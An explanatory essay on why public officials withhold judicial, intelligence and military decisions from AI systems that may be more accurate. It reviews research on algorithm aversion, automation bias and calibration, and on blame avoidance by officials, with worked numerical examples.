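# Why officials withhold high-stakes decisions from more accurate AI systems

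## What officials withhold and how accuracy is compared

Public officials in many countries now work with computer systems that can make the same judgments they do. On some tasks the systems are more accurate on average than people, but officials still make the final decision. This practice is called withholding. Lawyers, psychologists, soldiers and safety engineers have written about it, and they disagree about whether it protects people or harms them.

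A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a statistical tool's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. An intelligence analyst judging whether a ceasefire will hold may have a probability from a forecasting system. An air defence officer deciding whether a fast radar track is a missile or an airliner may have a classification from the battery's software. Even if tests show that each system makes fewer mistakes than people do at the same task, the judge still signs the order, the analyst still writes the estimate, and the officer still decides whether to fire. The evidence on whether such systems are more accurate in practice differs a good deal between courts, intelligence agencies and air defence batteries.

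### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system authority over a decision. How much authority varies:

1. The system informs. It gathers, sorts or scores material, and the official draws the conclusion.
2. The system recommends. It proposes a particular decision, which takes effect only if the official accepts it.
3. The system acts unless stopped. Its decision takes effect by default, and the official has some period in which to block it.
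4. The system acts alone. Nobody looks at the individual case beforehand, though people write the rules in advance and may check a sample later.

A system that only informs officials has no authority, so strictly speaking, delegation starts when a system recommends a decision. Human review means that an official can accept or reject the system's output before it takes effect. An override occurs when the official rejects the output and makes a different decision. An official who must approve each recommendation still withholds the decision from the system, but one who can only veto recommendations has delegated most of it, especially if the veto must come within seconds.

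Military definitions categorize systems differently. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The term therefore covers both weapons that act unless an operator stops them and weapons that act alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

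How much autonomy a system is allowed is also a separate question from its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), ties its five levels of allowed autonomy to the accountability an organisation is willing to assume. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, grades authority by type of use. An agent doing administrative work could query and consolidate logistics or financial data with some freedom. At the level of a theatre of operations, it could propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. Close to the fighting, it could issue alerts and suggestions, but every effect on a weapon would be under direct human control. This grading is based on military hierarchy, need-to-know and least privilege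 (no more access than the task requires), not on how often the agent is right.

As far as public documents show, governments have gone furthest in letting AI systems inform and recommend. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or in pilot at 1,818. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while holding commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Every US combatant command already uses Maven, a digital mission-control platform built by Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With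 Focus on Maven* (2026). In April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. By December its officials were setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that had been proposed only two months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

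An AI system can still influence decisions that officials keep for themselves. Maven can identify potential targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to a Pentagon official in a video that ABC 17 News described. Even a commander who rejects half of those targets has spent time reviewing the system's selection. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes the general point that a person can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines which options that person has. Time pressure narrows the choice further. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's model has recommended. The screen shows a confidence figure of 0.94, and there are thirty seconds for the legal adviser. The officer, who formally still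 holds the decision, authorises the strike.

The way a screen presents AI advice can change people's decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. The participants always made the final decision. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw the separate verdicts it reached from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers fixed the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right. Yet participants who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

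### What "more accurate" means

A yes-or-no judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a warning of a danger that does not exist, as when a court jails a defendant who would have returned for trial or an air-defense battery treats an airliner as a missile. A false negative is a failure to detect a real danger. Simply counting errors gives both kinds equal weight, but officials seldom consider them equally bad.

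Many systems produce probabilities, and these need other measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which that forecaster assigns a 30% chance will occur. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared error of probability forecasts:

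Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, three of ten ceasefires collapse within a month, all of them among the first five. An analyst and two AI systems each forecast the chance that each ceasefire will collapse, and a ministry treats any forecast above 50% as a warning.

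| | Forecast for ceasefires 1–5 (three collapse) | Forecast for ceasefires 6–10 (none collapse) | Well calibrated? | Brier score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 | 0 | 3 |
| System A | 60% | 0% | Yes | 0.12 | 2 | 0 |
| System B | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |

Each of the three collapses adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the analyst's score, and each of the seven survivals adds (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for a total of 2.1 over ten forecasts. The analyst is perfectly calibrated but close to useless, because every ceasefire gets the same 30% chance of collapse. System A is also calibrated, but it distinguishes shaky ceasefires from solid ones, so its Brier score is much better. System B issues the same warnings as System A but with more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

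Both systems make two errors and the analyst makes three, so the systems do better on a simple count. But if a false alarm does twice the damage of a missed collapse, the analyst's three misses do 3 units of damage and each system's two false alarms do 4, so the analyst does better. The ministry can respond by raising its threshold for issuing warnings. A warning is worth issuing only when the expected damage from silence, p × 1, exceeds the expected damage from a false alarm, (1 − p) × 2, which means p must be above two thirds. At that threshold, System A issues no warnings and ties with the analyst at 3 units. System B, which puts its warnings at 100%, still issues all five and does 4 units of damage. Calibration lets an official set the threshold according to the damage each kind of mistake does. The 0.94 shown to the Australian officer is useful only if about 94 in every 100 such recommendations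 turn out to be right, which the officer can't verify from the screen.

Whether an AI system is "more accurate" depends on the task, the set of cases and the measured outcome, and a change in any of them can reverse the ranking. In the used-car experiment, for example, the researchers set the model's accuracy at 75% by choosing 64 listings, half of them overpriced, so that the model was right on three-quarters of the overpriced listings and three-quarters of the others. "Right" meant agreement with three automotive experts. The study excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Every participant received the model's advice, so the experiment provides no accuracy figure for people working alone.

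If the same model were used in a market where one listing in ten is overpriced, and it were still right about 75% of both overpriced and reasonable listings, it would flag 7.5 of the 10 overpriced listings in every 100 and 22.5 of the 90 reasonable ones. Only a quarter of its warnings would be correct, down from three quarters in the experiment's pool. A person who called every price reasonable would be more accurate than the model, at 90%, but would miss every overpriced listing.

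The outcome used to measure accuracy also needs scrutiny. Courts can record a new arrest, which does not always mean a new crime, and they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The system's task may also differ from the official's, since a risk score forecasts one event, whereas a sentence also has to fit the offence. Measured accuracy also depends on the cases tested. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as keeping up performance across varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Test results mostly measure reliability, and an enemy who changes tactics can quickly take an air defence system outside its tested conditions.

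### Following and rejecting advice

When a system gives advice and a person makes the final decision, four outcomes are possible. Mishra and colleagues take their names for these outcomes from earlier research, and the percentages show how often each occurred in their 3,840 trials.

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Correct adherence (54.2%) | Detrimental adherence (15.3%) |
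| Person overrides it | Detrimental override (20.8%) | Corrective override (9.7%) |

For any yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the person and the system together equals the system's own accuracy, minus the detrimental overrides, plus the corrective ones. In this experiment, that was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%. Human review raises accuracy only where corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. Here, detrimental overrides were about twice as common, so participants would have done better by accepting every verdict. But they were ordinary car buyers paid a flat fee of £2.50, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how judges or officers behave.

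Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. It leads to detrimental overrides, but one such override proves little, because a sensible reason for doubt will sometimes turn out to be mistaken. The evidence for aversion is a series of cases in which overrides make results worse overall. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice, or its silence, when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. Silence counts because an operator who sees no alarm may stop looking for problems. Automation bias is one kind of detrimental adherence, but not the only kind, because sometimes nobody could have known that the advice was bad.

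The table shows that the same group of people can both reject correct advice and accept incorrect advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the experiment's plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, which added the separate verdicts and written explanations, but corrective overrides fell from 10.9% of trials to 8.9%. Participants agreed with the AI more often, with no sign that they had become better at spotting its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, and to act on the difference, as central to "appropriate reliance".

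The four-way table cannot distinguish influence from coincidence, because somebody who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that starts from the person's own first judgment and defines over-reliance as abandoning a right answer for the system's wrong one. This scheme cannot be applied to a judge who reads the risk score before forming a view, because there is no first judgment to compare.

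Withholding decisions from an AI system is different from algorithm aversion. Withholding concerns who makes the decision, so an official can withhold every decision and still follow every recommendation the system gives. An agency can also withhold decisions for reasons other than doubts about the system's accuracy.

### Five views of withholding

On one view, withholding is an error of judgment in which officials distrust systems more than the record warrants, as experiments on aversion suggest, and other people suffer the consequences. A less charitable explanation is blame avoidance, in which officials choose the option that exposes them to the least blame, whatever its expected results. Defenders of responsibility retention want a named person to give reasons and answer for the outcome. Their aim is to prevent a responsibility gap, a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for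 because a machine made the decision. Others defend human review as a safety margin, extra protection in case a system fails in a way its tests did not reveal. Critics of both defences warn of hidden risk, a danger that persists unmeasured because people assume that human control has removed it.

Some of these views explain why officers withhold decisions from AI systems, and others address whether they should. An officer may withhold a decision out of fear of blame and still be right to do so.

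## The view that withholding is a costly error

People who think withholding is a mistake start from a long series of studies comparing human judgment with formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises two reviews of such studies. In the first, published in 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts about outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better than the people. In the second, published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. The formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average and won far more often than the humans did.

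Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* compares two ways of combining information, rather than ways of gathering it. In the "clinical" method, a person thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues; in the "mechanical" method, an equation turns the facts into a prediction. The facts can include an interviewer's ratings, so an expert who notices something important about a prisoner can still contribute it. The problem is letting the expert also decide how much it should count. Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found the mechanical method almost always as good or better.

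"As good or better" includes ties, and a general record like this can't show that a particular bail tool beats a particular court. But it does put the burden of proof on the official. An official who overrides a well-tested formula is betting on being an exception to a pattern that has held for decades, and other people are harmed if the official is wrong. If a system gets 70 cases in 100 right and the official gets 60, leaving the decision with the official means ten more mistakes in every hundred cases.

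### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues studied why people stay with the weaker method. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read a few facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how that student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

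The researchers randomly split participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the right answers. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

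The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Three more of the studies varied whether participants saw the model perform, and all three produced the same result. In one of them, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Two used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, in which the human forecasts contained nearly twice as much error as the model's.

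Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human forecaster make predictions. The model did better for 610 of them (83%), but the 741 were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it a little above 3 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.6 among those who had seen it. People's confidence in their own forecasts was about the same whether or not they had seen their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's.

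Part of the reason may be that people expected far too much. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. They expected to place about 17 correctly themselves and placed two. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts halved their estimate for the model, and those who had seen only their own halved their estimate for themselves, so people also lowered their expectations after seeing human error. The evidence for a double standard is therefore clearer in people's stated confidence and choices than in their numerical predictions.

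It is reasonable to think less of a disappointing model, but not to abandon it for something worse, as some people in that study did against their own beliefs. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The drop was modest, but everyone who switched to their own forecasts could expect to lose money.

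These experiments may overstate the case against officials, because the participants knew nothing that the model didn't and so had no good reason to depart from it. Officials may have information the model lacks, which could justify an override. For example, a judge may know that a defendant has just found work, or an air defence officer may have heard a pilot on the radio.

### Why people reject better advice

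Two proposed causes are intolerance of machine error and a belief that people have abilities no formula can match. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the human forecaster with the model, skill by skill. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, and people were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and spotting underrated candidates. They also thought people were better at detecting exceptions to the rule when the forecasts were about students, but saw no difference in this skill when the forecasts were about airline passengers.

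The belief about exceptions is probably the most important one for officials, because an official who accepts that a tool is better on average can still think that this case is different. Every case is different in some way, so an official can always find a reason to make an exception. The belief is worth acting on only if the cases officials pick out as exceptions turn out better under their own judgment.

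In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn theorized that people know algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect. The 2015 experiments count against this theory. In every group that was asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the person to make a perfect forecast.

People may also dislike having no control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model and were told that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with their own. Both groups with some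 control also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model.

Once people had some control, giving them more made little difference. In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47% accepted a model they couldn't change, compared with 68% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10. Most didn't use their full allowance, and those with a 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

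This remedy may not work for officials, because courts and armies rarely limit overrides in this way. An official who can reject a recommendation can usually reject it entirely, and as often as seems right. An experiment with the airline task, in an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, shows why such limits matter. In it, 77% of participants chose the model when they could replace ten of its 20 forecasts, compared with 47% when they could change nothing. Yet the first group's forecasts were no more accurate, partly because some people who used the model made large changes to its forecasts. Small adjustments also make little sense for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a defendant.

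A fourth possible cause is opacity. People may reject a system because they can't see how it reaches its answers, and if so, showing them should help. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles a city's residents would rent in a given hour. About half saw charts of exactly how temperature, time of day and other factors changed the model's prediction. Again, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The charts had a small effect that could have been due to chance. Only 180 participants could choose whether to use the model, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, but lack of control looks like the stronger cause.

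The same experiment also gives reason not to treat every departure from a model as an error. Sixty-eight participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions. At least some people could start from the model's answer and improve on it.

### Whether aversion grows with the stakes

In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) found that people reject algorithms more often when more depends on the decision, which is when rejecting them can do the most harm. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offered a service, and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it. The students were told that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which the experimenters decided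 by drawing from a pack of cards with the same odds. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

Of the students, 71 considered a serious service (driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal case files) and the other 72 considered a less serious one (matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). In the first group 49.3% chose human experts, compared with 29.2% in the second. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most harm.

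Nearly half of the students chose the worse odds when the imagined stakes were high, which critics of withholding consider the most troubling result in the literature. The sums were easy, and the students knew the odds, so they didn't need to learn from experience which option was better.

The experiment shows less clearly why they did so. Filiz and colleagues say that only the gravity of the consequences differed between the groups, but criminal files and recipes differ in other ways too. Some students may have thought that a person ought to judge an accused person, even if less accurately. Others may have thought that a machine's mistakes in reading a scan would be worse than a doctor's, which a success rate can't rule out. Fear of blame could produce the same choice. And nobody's health or liberty was really at stake, so a student could express unease about machines at a cost of 40 cents.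 The result shows that a higher success rate doesn't settle the matter for many people, but not that all of them were confused.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments seem to contradict this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks in their six experiments included making estimates about an image and forecasting the popularity of songs and romantic attraction.

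Some of the conflict is about what "aversion" means. In a footnote that Filiz and colleagues quote, Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when those experiments tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues agree on the facts, and point out in their 2016 paper that most of their earlier participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. People can start out favoring algorithms and turn against them after seeing them err.

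The preference for algorithms also has limits, which tend to apply to officials. It was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate. A judge or an intelligence analyst usually has both a personal opinion and years of experience, and has often heard about a system's failures as well. People in the experiments were most resistant to algorithms under these three conditions.

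Surveys of working professionals are consistent with this view, but they are weaker evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. Some of the others may have had no suitable tool, or a poor one, and low use counts as aversion only where the tool would have done better than the psychologist.

### Tests with a military task

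Most of this research used students or online workers and had nothing to do with government. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a task closer to the decisions that officials withhold. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

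Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were wholly or partly hidden. After their first answer, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

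Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then settle as they learned more about it, and their results roughly matched. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. They liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for officials, a short introduction to AI could turn too little trust into too much. The finding about people with the most background calls for some caution, because "background" combined knowledge with familiarity and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly.

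Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair stand-in for the military because identifying aircraft is a simple skill and fairly junior personnel do it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. One danger they had in mind was that people would reject a correct identification by a machine. They see this in the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

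The cadets changed their answers less often. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%, but the gap runs the same way in both. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

| | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
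| Switched to match wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to match correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets judge when to trust AI better than similar civilians do, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but say they can't prove the cause. On that reading, future officers discard good information nearly half the time, which would strongly support the view that withholding is costly.

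The second row of the table can't support that conclusion. The numbers of rounds are about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. Since about half the advice was right, cadets would have received correct advice in roughly 258 rounds, and 229 failures to switch would mean that they rejected it nine times in ten. It is much more likely that the 229 include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already correct, in which case agreeing with the AI from the start would count as aversion to it.

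The first row holds up better. If wrong advice arrived in about half the rounds, cadets followed it around 8% of the time and the public around 18%. The paper's regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone gives nearly the same figures, 8.3% and 18.2%. The difference is real, but it may have little to do with trust in AI. Cadets were also reluctant to change their answers when the adviser was human, switching 6.1% of the time against 11.1% for the public, by the paper's lower set of figures. They were also much better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Cadets therefore had more reason to keep their first answers.

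Kahn and colleagues control for practice scores in their regression, and cadets still followed wrong advice less often than civilians with the same score. But five untimed practice rounds are a rough measure of how well someone identifies half-hidden aircraft in ten seconds, so some of the difference in skill probably remains. Better evidence for their reading is that cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. A sensible user would pay attention to testing, but doing so didn't help in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other.

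The estimated split supports the paper's claim a little more. By that estimate, cadets switched to correct advice in about 29 rounds and the public in about 78, or 11% and 10% of the rounds where the advice was right. Cadets presumably had fewer mistakes to correct, so a similar rate of correction would mean they accepted good advice more readily. But the numbers are so small that a dozen rounds either way could change that conclusion.

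Even a clear answer would not test the main charge against officials, which is that they reject AI systems more accurate than they are. The AI's advice in this experiment was right only about half the time, so a cadet who could identify three aircraft in four did best by ignoring it, except when unsure. To test the charge, researchers would have to give officers a system that errs less often than they do.

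## The view that officials are avoiding blame

An official can know that a system makes fewer mistakes and still have a selfish reason not to use it. If a judge follows a tool's advice and releases a defendant who then kills someone, the judge's name is on the order, and the tool's good record in thousands of other cases will be little comfort. Like distrust, blame avoidance can lead officials to reject good advice, but it does not require them to misjudge the system.

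### Losses, gains and visible failures

The theory was originally about elected politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to others and joining whichever side is winning. They also give up discretion, even when using it would earn them credit.

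In *The Blame Game* (2011), Hood describes officials at every level of government avoiding blame in the same ways, through what they say in public, how they divide up responsibilities and which routines they adopt. An official who followed a routine can point to it afterwards as a defence. Hood thinks blame also has some value, because it can help establish who was responsible.

An official who fears blame has little to gain from adopting a more accurate AI system. If it halves the number of mistakes, nobody can tell which people it saved, so nobody thanks the official. Each remaining mistake has an identifiable victim and may lead a reporter to ask questions. The official will therefore guard against the failures that other people can see, which may be only a small share of the total.

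But Weaver's best-known example is of politicians handing decisions to a formula. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied indexing, which automatically adjusts benefits, pay or tax brackets for inflation. By then, programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexing provisions. Without them, legislators could have voted for higher social security benefits in election years and taken the credit. They often gave up that chance because they worried more about being blamed for unpopular decisions. Under indexing, a formula sets each payment and nobody reviews it, so fear of blame can push decisions towards a mechanical procedure as well as away from one.

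### Defensive decisions in a public administration

Officials admit to protecting themselves. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a decision as defensive if a manager passed over the best option for the organisation and chose one that protected the manager from possible bad consequences. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

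The researchers think these figures are too low. Their invitation was passed down from manager to manager, and those who feared what their staff would report may not have forwarded it. People also tend to understate their own bad conduct. But the figures could also overstate blame avoidance. Of the 298 usable examples of defensive decisions that managers gave, 13% were about a lack of staff or other resources. Another 4% were about a lack of motivation, as when an office kept a bad IT contractor because nobody made the effort to find a better one.

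Most of the rest concerned people the managers worked with. In 35% of the examples, managers were avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% they were giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior employee who was damaging the team to avoid a confrontation. Another was pressured from above into hiring an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider. Politics came up in only 9% of the examples, and managers whose work was directly influenced by local politicians did not make defensive decisions more often than others. Few managers mentioned legal consequences.

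Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than for someone to blame. In a follow-up survey, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (*Coping with uncertainty*, 2025) put the cost of defensive decisions in missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, which they call a first estimate. They also concluded that a leader's authenticity can make up for a team in which people don't feel safe admitting mistakes. However, UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) points out that the study seems to test whether these things are correlated, which can't show that one causes another.

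The two surveys make it plausible that officials knowingly choose a worse option to protect themselves, but neither was about AI, so they don't show whether withholding a decision from an AI system protects an official.

### When withholding is the safer choice

Suppose that an official errs in 4% of cases and a system in 2%, and that every error comes to light. In 1,000 cases, the official would make 40 errors and the system 20. The official could then expect less blame from withholding the decisions only if each of the system's errors brought the official more than twice as much blame as each of the official's own.

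| Blame for each delegated error (*b*) | Total blame if the official withholds | Total blame if the official delegates | Safer choice for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | Delegate |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | Delegate |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | No difference |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | Withhold |

When *b* is 3, the official escapes 20 units of blame by withholding, and 20 more people suffer a mistake.

In general, *b* must exceed the official's error rate divided by the system's. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, a delegated error would have to draw more than four times the blame of an official's own. Fear of blame should therefore become a weaker reason for withholding decisions as systems improve, unless people start to expect perfection and become angrier about each remaining error.

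When delegated errors draw less blame, the same motive can lead officials to delegate too much. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the system errs in 6% of cases, more often than the official. Delegating brings 60 × 0.5 = 30 units of blame, compared with 40 for withholding. An official who wants to avoid blame will delegate, and again 20 more people will suffer a mistake.

The choice also changes if some errors stay hidden. Suppose 10 of the official's 40 errors are releases that end in a crime, and the other 30 are needless detentions that nobody discovers. The more accurate system makes 15 bad releases and 5 needless detentions. Even if people blame officials equally for the system's bad releases and their own, the official gets 10 units of blame by withholding the decision and 15 by delegating it, although the system makes half as many errors.

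Blame avoidance can explain why officials withhold decisions from AI systems or why they delegate them, depending on who would be blamed. This makes the theory easy to abuse, because anyone can explain an official's choice afterwards by assuming the right pattern of blame. A fair test has to measure who would be blamed separately from the choice itself.

### How the public blames a judge

Many legal scholars expected algorithms to protect officials from blame. Harry Surden, for example, argued that if a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the release turns out badly, critics will have a precise number to quote. Following the recommendation is safer because the judge can point to the score. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky offers some support for this idea.

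Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this view on the American public. Respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise the judge, who grants probation either on their advice or against their advice to send the defendant to prison. Respondents rated how much the judge was to blame from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers combined two samples, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and another of 1,842.

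The algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed the judge 9% more when the judge had followed the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more when the judge had overridden it. They blamed the algorithm too, but that did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. The differences in blame were small and did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge. A second study, with 1,423 people, used only the algorithm versions. Blame again rose in both cases, but the increases were smaller and could have been due to chance.

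The second study also offers a possible reason why following advice doesn't help. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment blamed the judge more. One wrote that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the extra blame was tiny and they advise caution about the estimate. When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. A judge who worries about blame might therefore choose differently depending on the audience.

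The rise in blame in these results is far smaller than the doubling that would make withholding the safer choice in the worked example. If a judge acting alone would score 0.5 for blame, a rise of 0.09 means each error brings about 1.2 times as much blame. Twenty errors with the tool would then bring about 24 units of blame, compared with 40 for the official's own errors. A rise of 0.09 would double the blame only if the judge acting alone scored 0.09, which is close to no blame for a release that ended in a death. If only these respondents' opinions mattered, a judge who wanted to avoid blame should use the more accurate tool.

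That conclusion applies only to tools that make recommendations. The judge made the final decision in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how people would react if a judge had let a system act alone. Every version also involved a release that went wrong, so the experiment didn't test reactions to a needless imprisonment.

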